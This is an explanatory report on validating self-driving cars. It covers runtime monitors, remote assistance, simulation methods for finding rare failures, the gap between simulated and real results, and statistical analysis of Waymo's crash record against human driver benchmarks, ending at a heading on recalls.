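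The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. If a camera is faulty, the car may be able to switch to a backup sensor. If an object belongs to a class the network has never learned, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any response that depends on getting a better answer from that network. Aslam and colleagues' 2026 design has several levels of fallback. The car can exclude a network whose output conflicts with the others', switch to a simpler lidar program without machine learning, stop, or pass control to a person in a control centre.

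They tested part of this design with a person lying on the ground in the car's path. The input monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the network learned that scene, but not that it would recognise other people in other positions. The researchers had not yet tested the switch to the simpler lidar program. That program identifies pedestrians by fitting shapes such as cylinders to the lidar points, so it might also have difficulty identifying someone lying down.

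Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants for scenes that the software cannot resolve. Koopman names four conditions for this to be safe:

1. The car must know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant must understand the scene, which may require watching what happened before the request. A live picture of a person on the ground does not show whether the car hit them or they tripped.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem. Some companies may not allow assistants to move a car remotely, for example.
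4. The assistant must rarely make mistakes, because the car often cannot correct them. If it asks whether a traffic light is green and the assistant wrongly says yes, it may drive through a red light.

The experiments on monitors are directly relevant to the first condition. A car will not request help if its monitor fails to detect that it has missed a pedestrian, and it will overwhelm its assistants if it requests help at every alarm. If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, a car with a false alarm every 10 seconds would need three assistants of its own. For one assistant to serve 20 cars, each car could request help at most once every 10 minutes, even if the requests never overlapped.

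Actual use appears to be closer to the second case. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. At 3%, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy for 60% of a shift. Vogt's figure measures how much help the cars requested, not how often they failed to request help they needed or how often the assistants were wrong.

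Koopman warns that a power cut could confuse many cars in a city at once, and that companies need enough staff to handle the surge in requests. If half of those 20 cars requested help at the same moment, the last would wait four and a half minutes for help, possibly while blocking a junction.

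## Searching for rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, a robotaxi company can repeatedly test events it cannot stage on real roads, such as a child running in front of a car, or a citywide blackout to see how many of its cars ask for help at once. Simulation could therefore shorten the wait for rare events that makes road testing slow. But its results apply to real roads only as far as the simulated traffic and sensor data resemble the real ones, and engineers have the least real data for checking this when a scenario is rare.

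### Replay and closed-loop simulation

The simplest simulated test replays a recording. Engineers feed the sensor data from a past drive to new software and compare its planned path with the one the car took. If the new software brakes where the recorded car did not, the next images still come from the original drive and show the street from places the braking car would not have reached. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

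Closed-loop simulation avoids this problem. In the loop that *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes, the driving model outputs steering and throttle commands, a simulation program updates the positions of the car and everything around it, and a generative model produces the next camera images, which go back to the driving model. In the fullest version, other road users also react, so a simulated driver brakes when the car ahead does.

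In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) showed how much replaying recordings can miss. They reconstructed 14 recorded street scenes, added a vehicle on course to hit the car in about four seconds, and tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD. On the original recordings, at most about 0.2% of the models' planned paths led to a collision within three seconds. In the closed-loop tests, without a step that corrects planned paths, UniAD crashed in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%. Both models usually hit even a stationary vehicle in their own lane. A simple rule that braked for anything the same networks detected close ahead hit the stationary vehicle in less than 10% of runs, so planning was at fault rather than perception.

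The closed-loop scenes were also far more dangerous than the recordings, so closed-loop testing alone does not explain the whole difference. The added vehicle followed a fixed path and did not react to the car. That is suitable for testing emergency braking, but not for testing merging or junctions where two drivers wait for each other.

### What plain sampling costs

Engineers can estimate a failure rate by having the simulator draw scenarios at random, with realistic frequencies, and counting the failures. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the general formula for the variance of such an estimate. If the car fails with probability p in each run, the formula implies that the standard error after n runs, as a share of p, is

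√((1 − p) / (n·p)) ≈ 1 / √(n·p)

For a standard error of 10%, the engineers need to see about 100 failures (n·p = 100). If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs, or 190 years of simulated driving at one minute per run. To be 95% confident of being within 10% of the true value, they would need nearly four times as many runs. The zero-failure bound requires only 3 million runs, but it gives just an upper limit and applies only if the car fails in none of them.

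### Importance sampling

Almost all of those 100 million runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ F(x_i) · P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

where F(x_i) is 1 if the car fails in scenario x_i and 0 if it doesn't. P is the probability of the scenario in ordinary traffic and Q its probability in the test. The ratio P/Q is the weight of each result.

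Suppose that in ordinary traffic a pedestrian steps out in one run in 10,000, and that the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. The failure probability is then one in a million. If testers make a pedestrian step out in half of the runs, the car fails in one run in 200. They weight each failure by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is still one in a million on average. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

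The reduction in simulation runs depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails when a lorry sheds its load, and the testers have accidentally made this 1,000 times rarer in simulation than in traffic. Each such failure would have a weight of 1,000, but most sets of runs would contain none, so the estimate would usually be too low. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends drawing some of the scenarios from ordinary conditions. If half are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 2.

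DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, also describes using a statistical model to find the dangerous region. The model estimates where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, is updated after each result, and is used to select the next tests near that boundary. In a simulated example of one car following another, this method's estimate of the failure rate settled faster than one from plain sampling. DNV adds that any limit on the failure rate obtained this way still depends on the simulator and the assumed frequencies being right.

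Testers also have to define failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind, which may or may not count as correct driving. The paper measures the shortest time to a collision during each run and estimates how often this falls below a safe limit in ordinary traffic, which avoids having to decide whether the driving was correct.

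### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers who want to fix a car may need examples of failures more than an exact rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in one. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

where each s is a state of the simulated world, each a is an action chosen by the search program, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. An action could be a pedestrian's next movement or an error in a sensor reading. The program tries many sequences and learns which choices lead to a crash without being too improbable.

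*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing, and found likely failures. Because the search maximises probability, it favours failures in which a pedestrian speeds up slightly while a sensor measures her position wrongly over those in which she suddenly sprints.

The search does not estimate how often the car fails. If the most likely path to a crash has a probability of one in a billion, it might be the only path, or there might be a thousand similar ones with a combined probability of one in a million. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, also report that the method tends to find crashes that no car could have avoided and to repeat the same kinds of failure. When they built knowledge about driving into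 the search, it found more varied failures.

### Traffic trained to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues combined a learned search with an estimate of the crash rate. They trained a neural network to control the vehicles around the tested car and choose when one of them should do something dangerous. Such a network is hard to train because of the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng describe.

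The "dense" in the title refers to how the researchers prepared the training data. They removed the long stretches of ordinary driving and kept the moments that demanded action, such as another driver running a red light, according to *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an account from Mcity, the University of Michigan test centre that hosted part of the work. The trained network makes such moments more common in the test, and importance weights correct the crash rate for this increase. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, puts the speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

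The researchers also drove a real car on an urban test track in Ann Arbor and a highway test track in Ypsilanti, using augmented reality so that all the surrounding vehicles were virtual. The car had real brakes, tyres and steering, and the dangerous manoeuvres put nobody at risk. Its sensors could not detect the virtual vehicles, so the experiment tested the car's decisions but not its perception. The speed-up is also measured against plain sampling from the same traffic model, so any error in that model affects the fast estimate as much as the slow one.

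TeraSim extends the method to pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks. The group used it to test the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The test again bypassed perception, because the researchers gave the planner the exact positions of all objects. A crash rate this high is also easy to measure without the method, since plain sampling would estimate it to within 10% in about 24,000 miles. The result is therefore useful evidence about Autoware, but only weak evidence that the method works on a car that rarely fails.

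In one crash, a vehicle cut in sharply and the simulated car braked to a stop, then set off again so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues point out that a fixed list of test scenarios would probably not contain this sequence, because it requires two unusual events in a row.

### Generated scenes for testing perception

Testing perception in simulation requires artificial sensor data as well as artificial traffic. Ljungbergh and colleagues reconstructed scenes from recordings with a neural renderer, a network that learns the shape and appearance of a street and can show it from new positions. The renderer produced errors when the simulated car moved far from the recorded route, and it could not show rain or pedestrians, who change shape as they walk.

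Generative models can produce scenes that nobody has recorded. Waymo (2026) describes its World Model, which adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the positions of other road users or, with a written instruction, the weather. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

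A test team could use such a model to simulate the child behind the van with hundreds of different vans, coats and lighting conditions. But the post contains no measurements of how closely the generated data match real sensor data. The car's networks may react to details that people do not notice, so an elephant that looks realistic to people does not show that the match is close enough.

Simulation may also miss failures when the simulator and the driving software share the same weaknesses. Waymo says that its driving software, its simulator and the critic that grades the driving all derive from one foundation model, which helps improvements spread between them. But if that model represents some kind of road user badly, the simulator may depict that road user inaccurately, the driving software may respond wrongly, and the critic may fail to flag the error. Waymo has published no test of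 how often this happens.

### Meteor and scenario boosting

Mobileye uses generated scenes to improve perception as well as to test it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, offer a method called scenario boosting as a remedy for the slow learning that their scaling argument predicts. Ordinary training minimises the average error, to which a failure on a fallen motorcyclist, seen in one example in a million, contributes almost nothing. Scenario boosting has a different objective:

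min over θ of max over s of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here s is a scenario that can be named in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a source of variations on it. L measures the error of the network f_θ on an input x with the correct answer y. The objective is to reduce the average error over variations of the worst scenario. Averaging protects against bad labels. A search for the single worst image might select a mislabelled one, but one wrong label among 100 variations has little effect on their average.

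Meteor, an AI agent that combines vision and language, looks for the scenario in which a perception network performs worst. In one example, it examines a network's failures and suggests that the network recognises a person only when the head, torso and legs are visible. It then searches millions of hours of recordings with phrases such as "feet hidden by car hood". If the network does much worse than average on the matching clips, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the clips on for training. Where there are too few recordings, a second tool, Genario, generates more examples. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes how Genario varies the light, weather, road layout and position of obstacles.

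The approach is promising because it concentrates training on failures that matter, and it could find cases such as a child half hidden by a van. But neither of the two posts, both from May 2026, reports measured results. A convincing evaluation would compare the model's error before and after training, using real test images that Meteor had not selected and Genario had not generated, and would check that performance had not declined in other situations.

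The objective also has limits that better results would not remove. It does not account for how common a scenario is, so it cannot be used to estimate a crash rate. It covers only failures that Meteor can name, and Mobileye deliberately leaves out "black swan" events, one-off combinations that it considers impossible to train against. If the tail is heavy, such combinations may account for much of the risk. Meteor also starts from failures in labelled data, so it inherits any gaps in the labels.

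### How far simulated and real results differ

Detectors sometimes do almost as well on artificial images as on real ones. Ljungbergh and colleagues compared detection on real and rendered images of the same street scenes. UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on the real images and 0.489 on the rendered ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The comparison left out pedestrians, the most important objects to detect in a city.

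*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) found that detections in real and rendered images agreed less as distance increased. Training the detectors on rendered images increased this agreement but usually made them somewhat worse on real images. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that a detector's performance dropped between real and simulated data mainly because the sensor data differed. It also reports that similar drops occur between real datasets from cars with different sensors, so simulation is not the only cause.

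Newer generative simulators can produce images that have nearly the same effect on driving as real ones. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave a planner real camera frames and a simulator's versions of them. The planner made the same decision to go or stop on 99.0% of frames, and its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres. This is very good for ordinary driving, but average agreement cannot establish that the simulator reproduces rare failures. If a real failure occurs in one frame in 100,000, the 1% of frames on which the decisions differ are 1,000 times more common than failures.

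Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared failures directly with a small model car on indoor tracks. They built a digital copy of the car and its surroundings and ran the same courses in both. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drove with virtual objects added to its real sensor data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track:

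| System and course | Real track | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed some real failures and predicted others that did not occur. To find out why it had missed the modular system's failures, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight runs on the real track, so perception errors had caused the failures. The simulated sensor data had been too clean to reproduce those errors. The experiment was small, and a full-size simulator would probably be more accurate, but this is one of the few studies to identify perception as the source of the difference between simulated and real results.

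Rebuilding simulated scenes from real recordings may narrow the gap between simulation and real driving. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested this in a single urban scenario and found that a camera-based driving model behaved more as it had on the real street when shown the rebuilt scene than when shown the simulator's standard graphics.

### Checking whether a simulator is credible

An engineer can check a simulator by running the same tests on a real car and counting how often the results disagree. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both false confidence, where the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. It also recommends reporting tests near the pass mark separately from routine ones. Otherwise, agreement on 99 easy tests could hide an error on the one that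 decides whether the car passes.

A simulator can also be good enough for one purpose but not another. In the interview study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), engineers at several companies said that a simulation suitable for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because it simplifies reflections and materials or leaves out objects that matter on the road. The credibility check therefore has to match the claim the simulator is used to support. A simulator only has to rank two software versions correctly to show that the new one is better, but it has to get the frequency of failures right to support a crash rate.

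Lambertenghi and Weissl's group reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, 76% of which tried to reduce it. The group sorted the studies' measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. Measurements of one stage are weak evidence about the final result, because better image quality may not change how the car drives, and a small timing error may decide whether it stops before a crossing. United Nations guidelines on testing automated cars also cover the evaluation of simulators.

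Paired tests can do more than check a simulator. Luo and colleagues use them to correct its estimates. With n paired tests and k further tests in simulation only, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)) · Var(F)

where F is the real-world result and ρ is its correlation with the simulated one. If ρ is 0.9 and simulation is practically unlimited, engineers need only about a fifth as many real tests for the same precision. If ρ is 0.5, they still need three-quarters as many. The estimate stays correct on average even if the simulator is biased, which is a real advantage. But Luo and colleagues did not design the method for rare failures, and measuring the correlation for those would require real examples of them.

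### Failures that the scenario model leaves out

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct for hazards the simulator leaves out. Suppose a car's true failure rate is two in a million. Half the failures involve pedestrians behind vans, which the simulator includes, and half involve a new type of scooter, which it doesn't. After 100 million runs, engineers would estimate a rate of one in a million, give or take 10%. After 10 billion runs, the margin would shrink to 1%, but the estimate would still be half the true rate.

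Importance sampling does not account for the scooter either. The scenario model gives the scooter a probability P(x) of zero, so the weight P/Q is also zero. Even if a tester adds a scooter by hand and the car hits it, the crash adds nothing to the estimate until someone decides how common scooters are. Adaptive stress testing also never selects the scooter, because it looks for probable paths to failure.

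Developers point to generative models and fleet logs, which keep widening the scenario model, when critics say that simulation only repeats what engineers have already imagined. A generative model trained on huge numbers of videos covers many objects and events that no test driver has met. Waymo's critic searches the fleet's logs for problematic driving, and its engineers turn those cases into training data and simulated tests. Mobileye receives data every day from more than 8 million vehicles. This is a strong answer to the critics, and these sources make the search for failures much broader than any hand-written list.

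Simulation is less useful for estimating how often rare events occur. A generator can produce a scene with an elephant on request, but that doesn't show how often elephants walk on roads. Fleet logs can provide that frequency for events that have happened several times. For an event that has never occurred in 200 million miles, they give only an upper limit of about one in 67 million miles. They also leave out harmless missed detections that nobody noticed.

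The lack of real examples also makes the generated sensor data hard to check. Engineers can compare a simulated pedestrian with millions of real ones, but they may have no lidar recording of an elephant. Waymo, which has simulated tens of billions of miles, still says that nothing can replace miles driven without a person at the wheel.

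## Crash rates of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. This driving tested the whole car in real traffic, including in scenarios nobody had thought to simulate. To judge the record, researchers have to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

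### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

Since 2021, a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars to NHTSA. Until June 2025 it covered almost any contact. Waymo calculates that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. People rarely call the police about such minor collisions, so a fair comparison with human drivers uses crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which companies must still report under the newer rules.

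The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. It also corrects for under-reporting. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the true rate is roughly the reported rate divided by 0.68. With this correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.67, which is 82% fewer. Without it, the human figure would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported.

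Crash rates for driverless fleets and human drivers must also use the same unit. A fleet's record includes each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate must count vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing the number of human crashes by the miles driven therefore makes a robotaxi look about 1.8 times worse, compared with human drivers, than it is.

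### Waymo's record by type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent by statistically significant amounts, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

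By June 2026 the distance was almost five times as long, and the pattern had held:

| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo | Airbag crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | – | – |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
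| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | – | – |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | – | – |

The counts include every crash, regardless of fault. Waymo's cars do best at avoiding crashes that a driver can prevent by seeing something in time, such as a pedestrian, a kerb or a car crossing the junction. They do less well when the other driver has most of the control. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of these another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines the company's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. The article identifies only one crash,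 the Santa Monica crash, in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly share the blame.

### An independent study and the insurance claims

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its doors. They judged the answer to be yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver.

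Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a rate 68% lower (60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the 82% in Waymo's own study. The two studies treat unreported crashes in opposite ways, so their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone.

Results for the smaller crash categories were less conclusive. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. This gives no sign that robotaxis cause such crashes by braking abruptly, though a small effect remains possible. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent than for human drivers, based on three crashes and with an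 interval from 62% fewer to 269% more. Waymo later counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists where 65 were expected, so the increase was probably not real.

Insurance claims are a third source of evidence, which doesn't depend on police reports and mostly covers crashes for which somebody blames the insured car. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, as summarised by Waymo, found 76% fewer claims for property damage over 3.8 million miles and none for bodily injury. A second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car on the road, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo collaborated on this work, so it is not independent of the company.

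### Other fleets

No comparable crash rates exist for the other American operators, because the law requires them to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none over the following months that Understanding AI examined, but it redacts most details of its crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla runs its service, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. That is about one every 300,000 miles, so a record without injury crashes would be unremarkable over that distance but impressive over ten million miles.

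An early study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, arguably a fairer benchmark than all drivers. But it covered only about one million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise, far too few to draw conclusions about serious injuries.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that fleets have, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Excluding Waymo gave a similar ratio of 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. This suggests that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but it can't show whether they crash more or less often than human drivers. The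 federal reports also cover only American roads, so they exclude the robotaxi services in Chinese cities.

### How much the serious-injury figure can bear

Waymo's most striking claim is 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer crashes. Together these two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo's cars had 3. Multiplying each area's benchmark rate by its mileage shows where they come from:

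| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9 | 1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 2 | 0 |

Even a count as small as 3 is enough to show a large reduction. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the fleet's long-run average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is 85% to 99% below the 58 expected. Chance alone therefore can't explain the result, and any serious doubt has to be about the 58 or how Waymo arrived at the 3.

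More than half of the expected crashes come from San Francisco, so the expected total depends heavily on the benchmark there. The count of actual serious crashes is also uncertain, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only on the basis of a police report and marks the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, there would be 8 serious crashes instead of 3, and the reduction would be 86%.

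### What the record says about deaths

Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a driver ran into an empty Waymo in standing traffic. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. The Waymo was also yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck a man who had entered the road and threw him into the path of a Waymo. The company told CBS News that its car had detected the man and slowed to about 5 mph (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

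The 271 million miles include only the first two crashes, because the Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas. Those two are probably among the three serious crashes in the table.

Nobody has blamed a Waymo for a death over that distance, so the zero-failure bound applies to deaths that the car causes. With 95% confidence, the rate of such deaths is at most 3 / 271.3 million, or about 11 per billion miles. A comparison with human drivers requires the rate at which they cause deaths, but the data of Teoh and colleagues show only how often they are involved in fatal crashes, which was 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 22 per billion. If half of those drivers were to blame, the human rate would also be 11 per billion, and Waymo's record would only just support the claim that its cars are no worse.

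Counting all fatal crashes involving the fleet, regardless of blame, gives a similar result. At the human rate, there would be about six in 271 million miles, and there were two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, which is slightly too often to conclude at the usual 95% standard that the fleet is safer. Meeting that standard would take 286 million miles with two fatal crashes, or 352 million with three. The total may have risen since. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported in November that a crash involving two Waymos had left one person with life-threatening injuries.

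Waymo says its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its record on serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, since similar crashes cause both. But this inference would fail if the cars had a rare fault that was unusually likely to kill.

### Objections and replies

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is open to criticism. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap, but without it the benchmark would still be 4.6, or 3.6 times as high. The main reason is probably that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, suburbs included, while Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems better for its purpose, but it makes a large difference. If the San Francisco benchmark for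 serious injuries were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall from 58 to about 35, and Waymo's cars would still have had 91% fewer than expected.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues regard comparisons with the average driver and with a careful driver as equally legitimate, but nobody records how many miles careful people drive. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver, the expected number would be 29, against Waymo's 3, a reduction of 90%.

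Empty cars are a subtler problem, since a robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymos in their final sample. In Jang's data, 28% of the driverless cars' more serious crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, and Jang attributes about 42% of the gap to empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. The airbag data are convincing support for the overall result, though some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty.

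Quartz reports the objection that Waymo's cars use only city streets that the company has mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark comes from the same cities. None of the five areas has much snow. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo suspended all freeway driving in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Even within the cities, the benchmark doesn't exactly match Waymo's driving. Almost half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe.

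The record also pools many versions of the software. Comparing Waymo's successive reports gives a rough check on the newer ones. Its figures to December 2025 imply 38 expected serious crashes and 3 actual ones over 171 million miles. Over the next six months and 100 million miles, the expected number rose by about 20 and the actual number did not rise. Police reports are most likely to be missing for the latest crashes, however, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that the recent software is no worse than the old.

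The record also reflects the work of remote assistants, so it supports a claim about the whole service with its current staffing, not about the perception network alone.

Waymo wrote most of the analyses, and even IIHS had to rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Jang's study shows that the wording of such reports matters. A language model given the companies' accounts identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had run into something. However, Waymo publishes data that let outsiders repeat its calculations, and a company would struggle to hide an injury known to the victim and the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS accepts the result on the present limited scale but considers the federal data too poor for monitoring a much larger fleet.

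### How a good average can hide a bad scenario

A fleet's crash rate is a sum over all the scenarios that its cars meet:

crash rate = Σ f_s · q_s

where f_s is how often scenario s occurs per mile and q_s is the probability that the car crashes in it. Crash records measure the sum. A low sum guarantees that common scenarios are fairly safe, but q_s can be 1 in any scenario that is rare enough.

Suppose Waymo's cars had another fault, which caused a serious injury every time a certain scenario arose, and the scenario arose once in 100 million miles. Over 271 million miles, the fault would add an average of two to three crashes to the existing 3. The fleet would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and no one could tell from the total that the cars always failed in that scenario. If the scenario arose once in a billion miles, the chance that the fleet had not yet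 encountered it would be 76%.

Splitting the data into finer categories helps only while each category contains enough crashes. Human drivers would have had about 93 injury crashes with pedestrians over the distance Waymo's cars drove. If one in a hundred of those involved a child stepping out between queuing cars, human drivers would be expected to have 0.93 such crashes. Even if Waymo's cars had none, the zero-failure bound would allow an average of up to 3, so the record would be compatible with a car three times as dangerous as a human driver in that situation.

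Jang describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) in which such a difference did appear. Automated cars had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk. The data mixed driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, so the figure doesn't describe Waymo's fleet, but it shows that automated cars can do well in most conditions and still do badly in a particular light.

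If one car in a fleet misjudges an unusual junction, every car running the same software will probably make the same mistake there, whereas a person who misjudges it is a danger only when driving there. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a scenario that occurs once in 100 million miles comes up about every six months, and with ten times as many cars it would come up every two or three weeks.

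Some failures don't appear in the crash rate. In Austin, Waymo's cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and no serious ones. But School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reported in early 2026 that they were still illegally passing stopped school buses there, after several attempts to correct the fault. Passing a stopped bus injures nobody unless a child is crossing, so a car could do it many times without crashing.

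## Investigations and recalls after failures on the road

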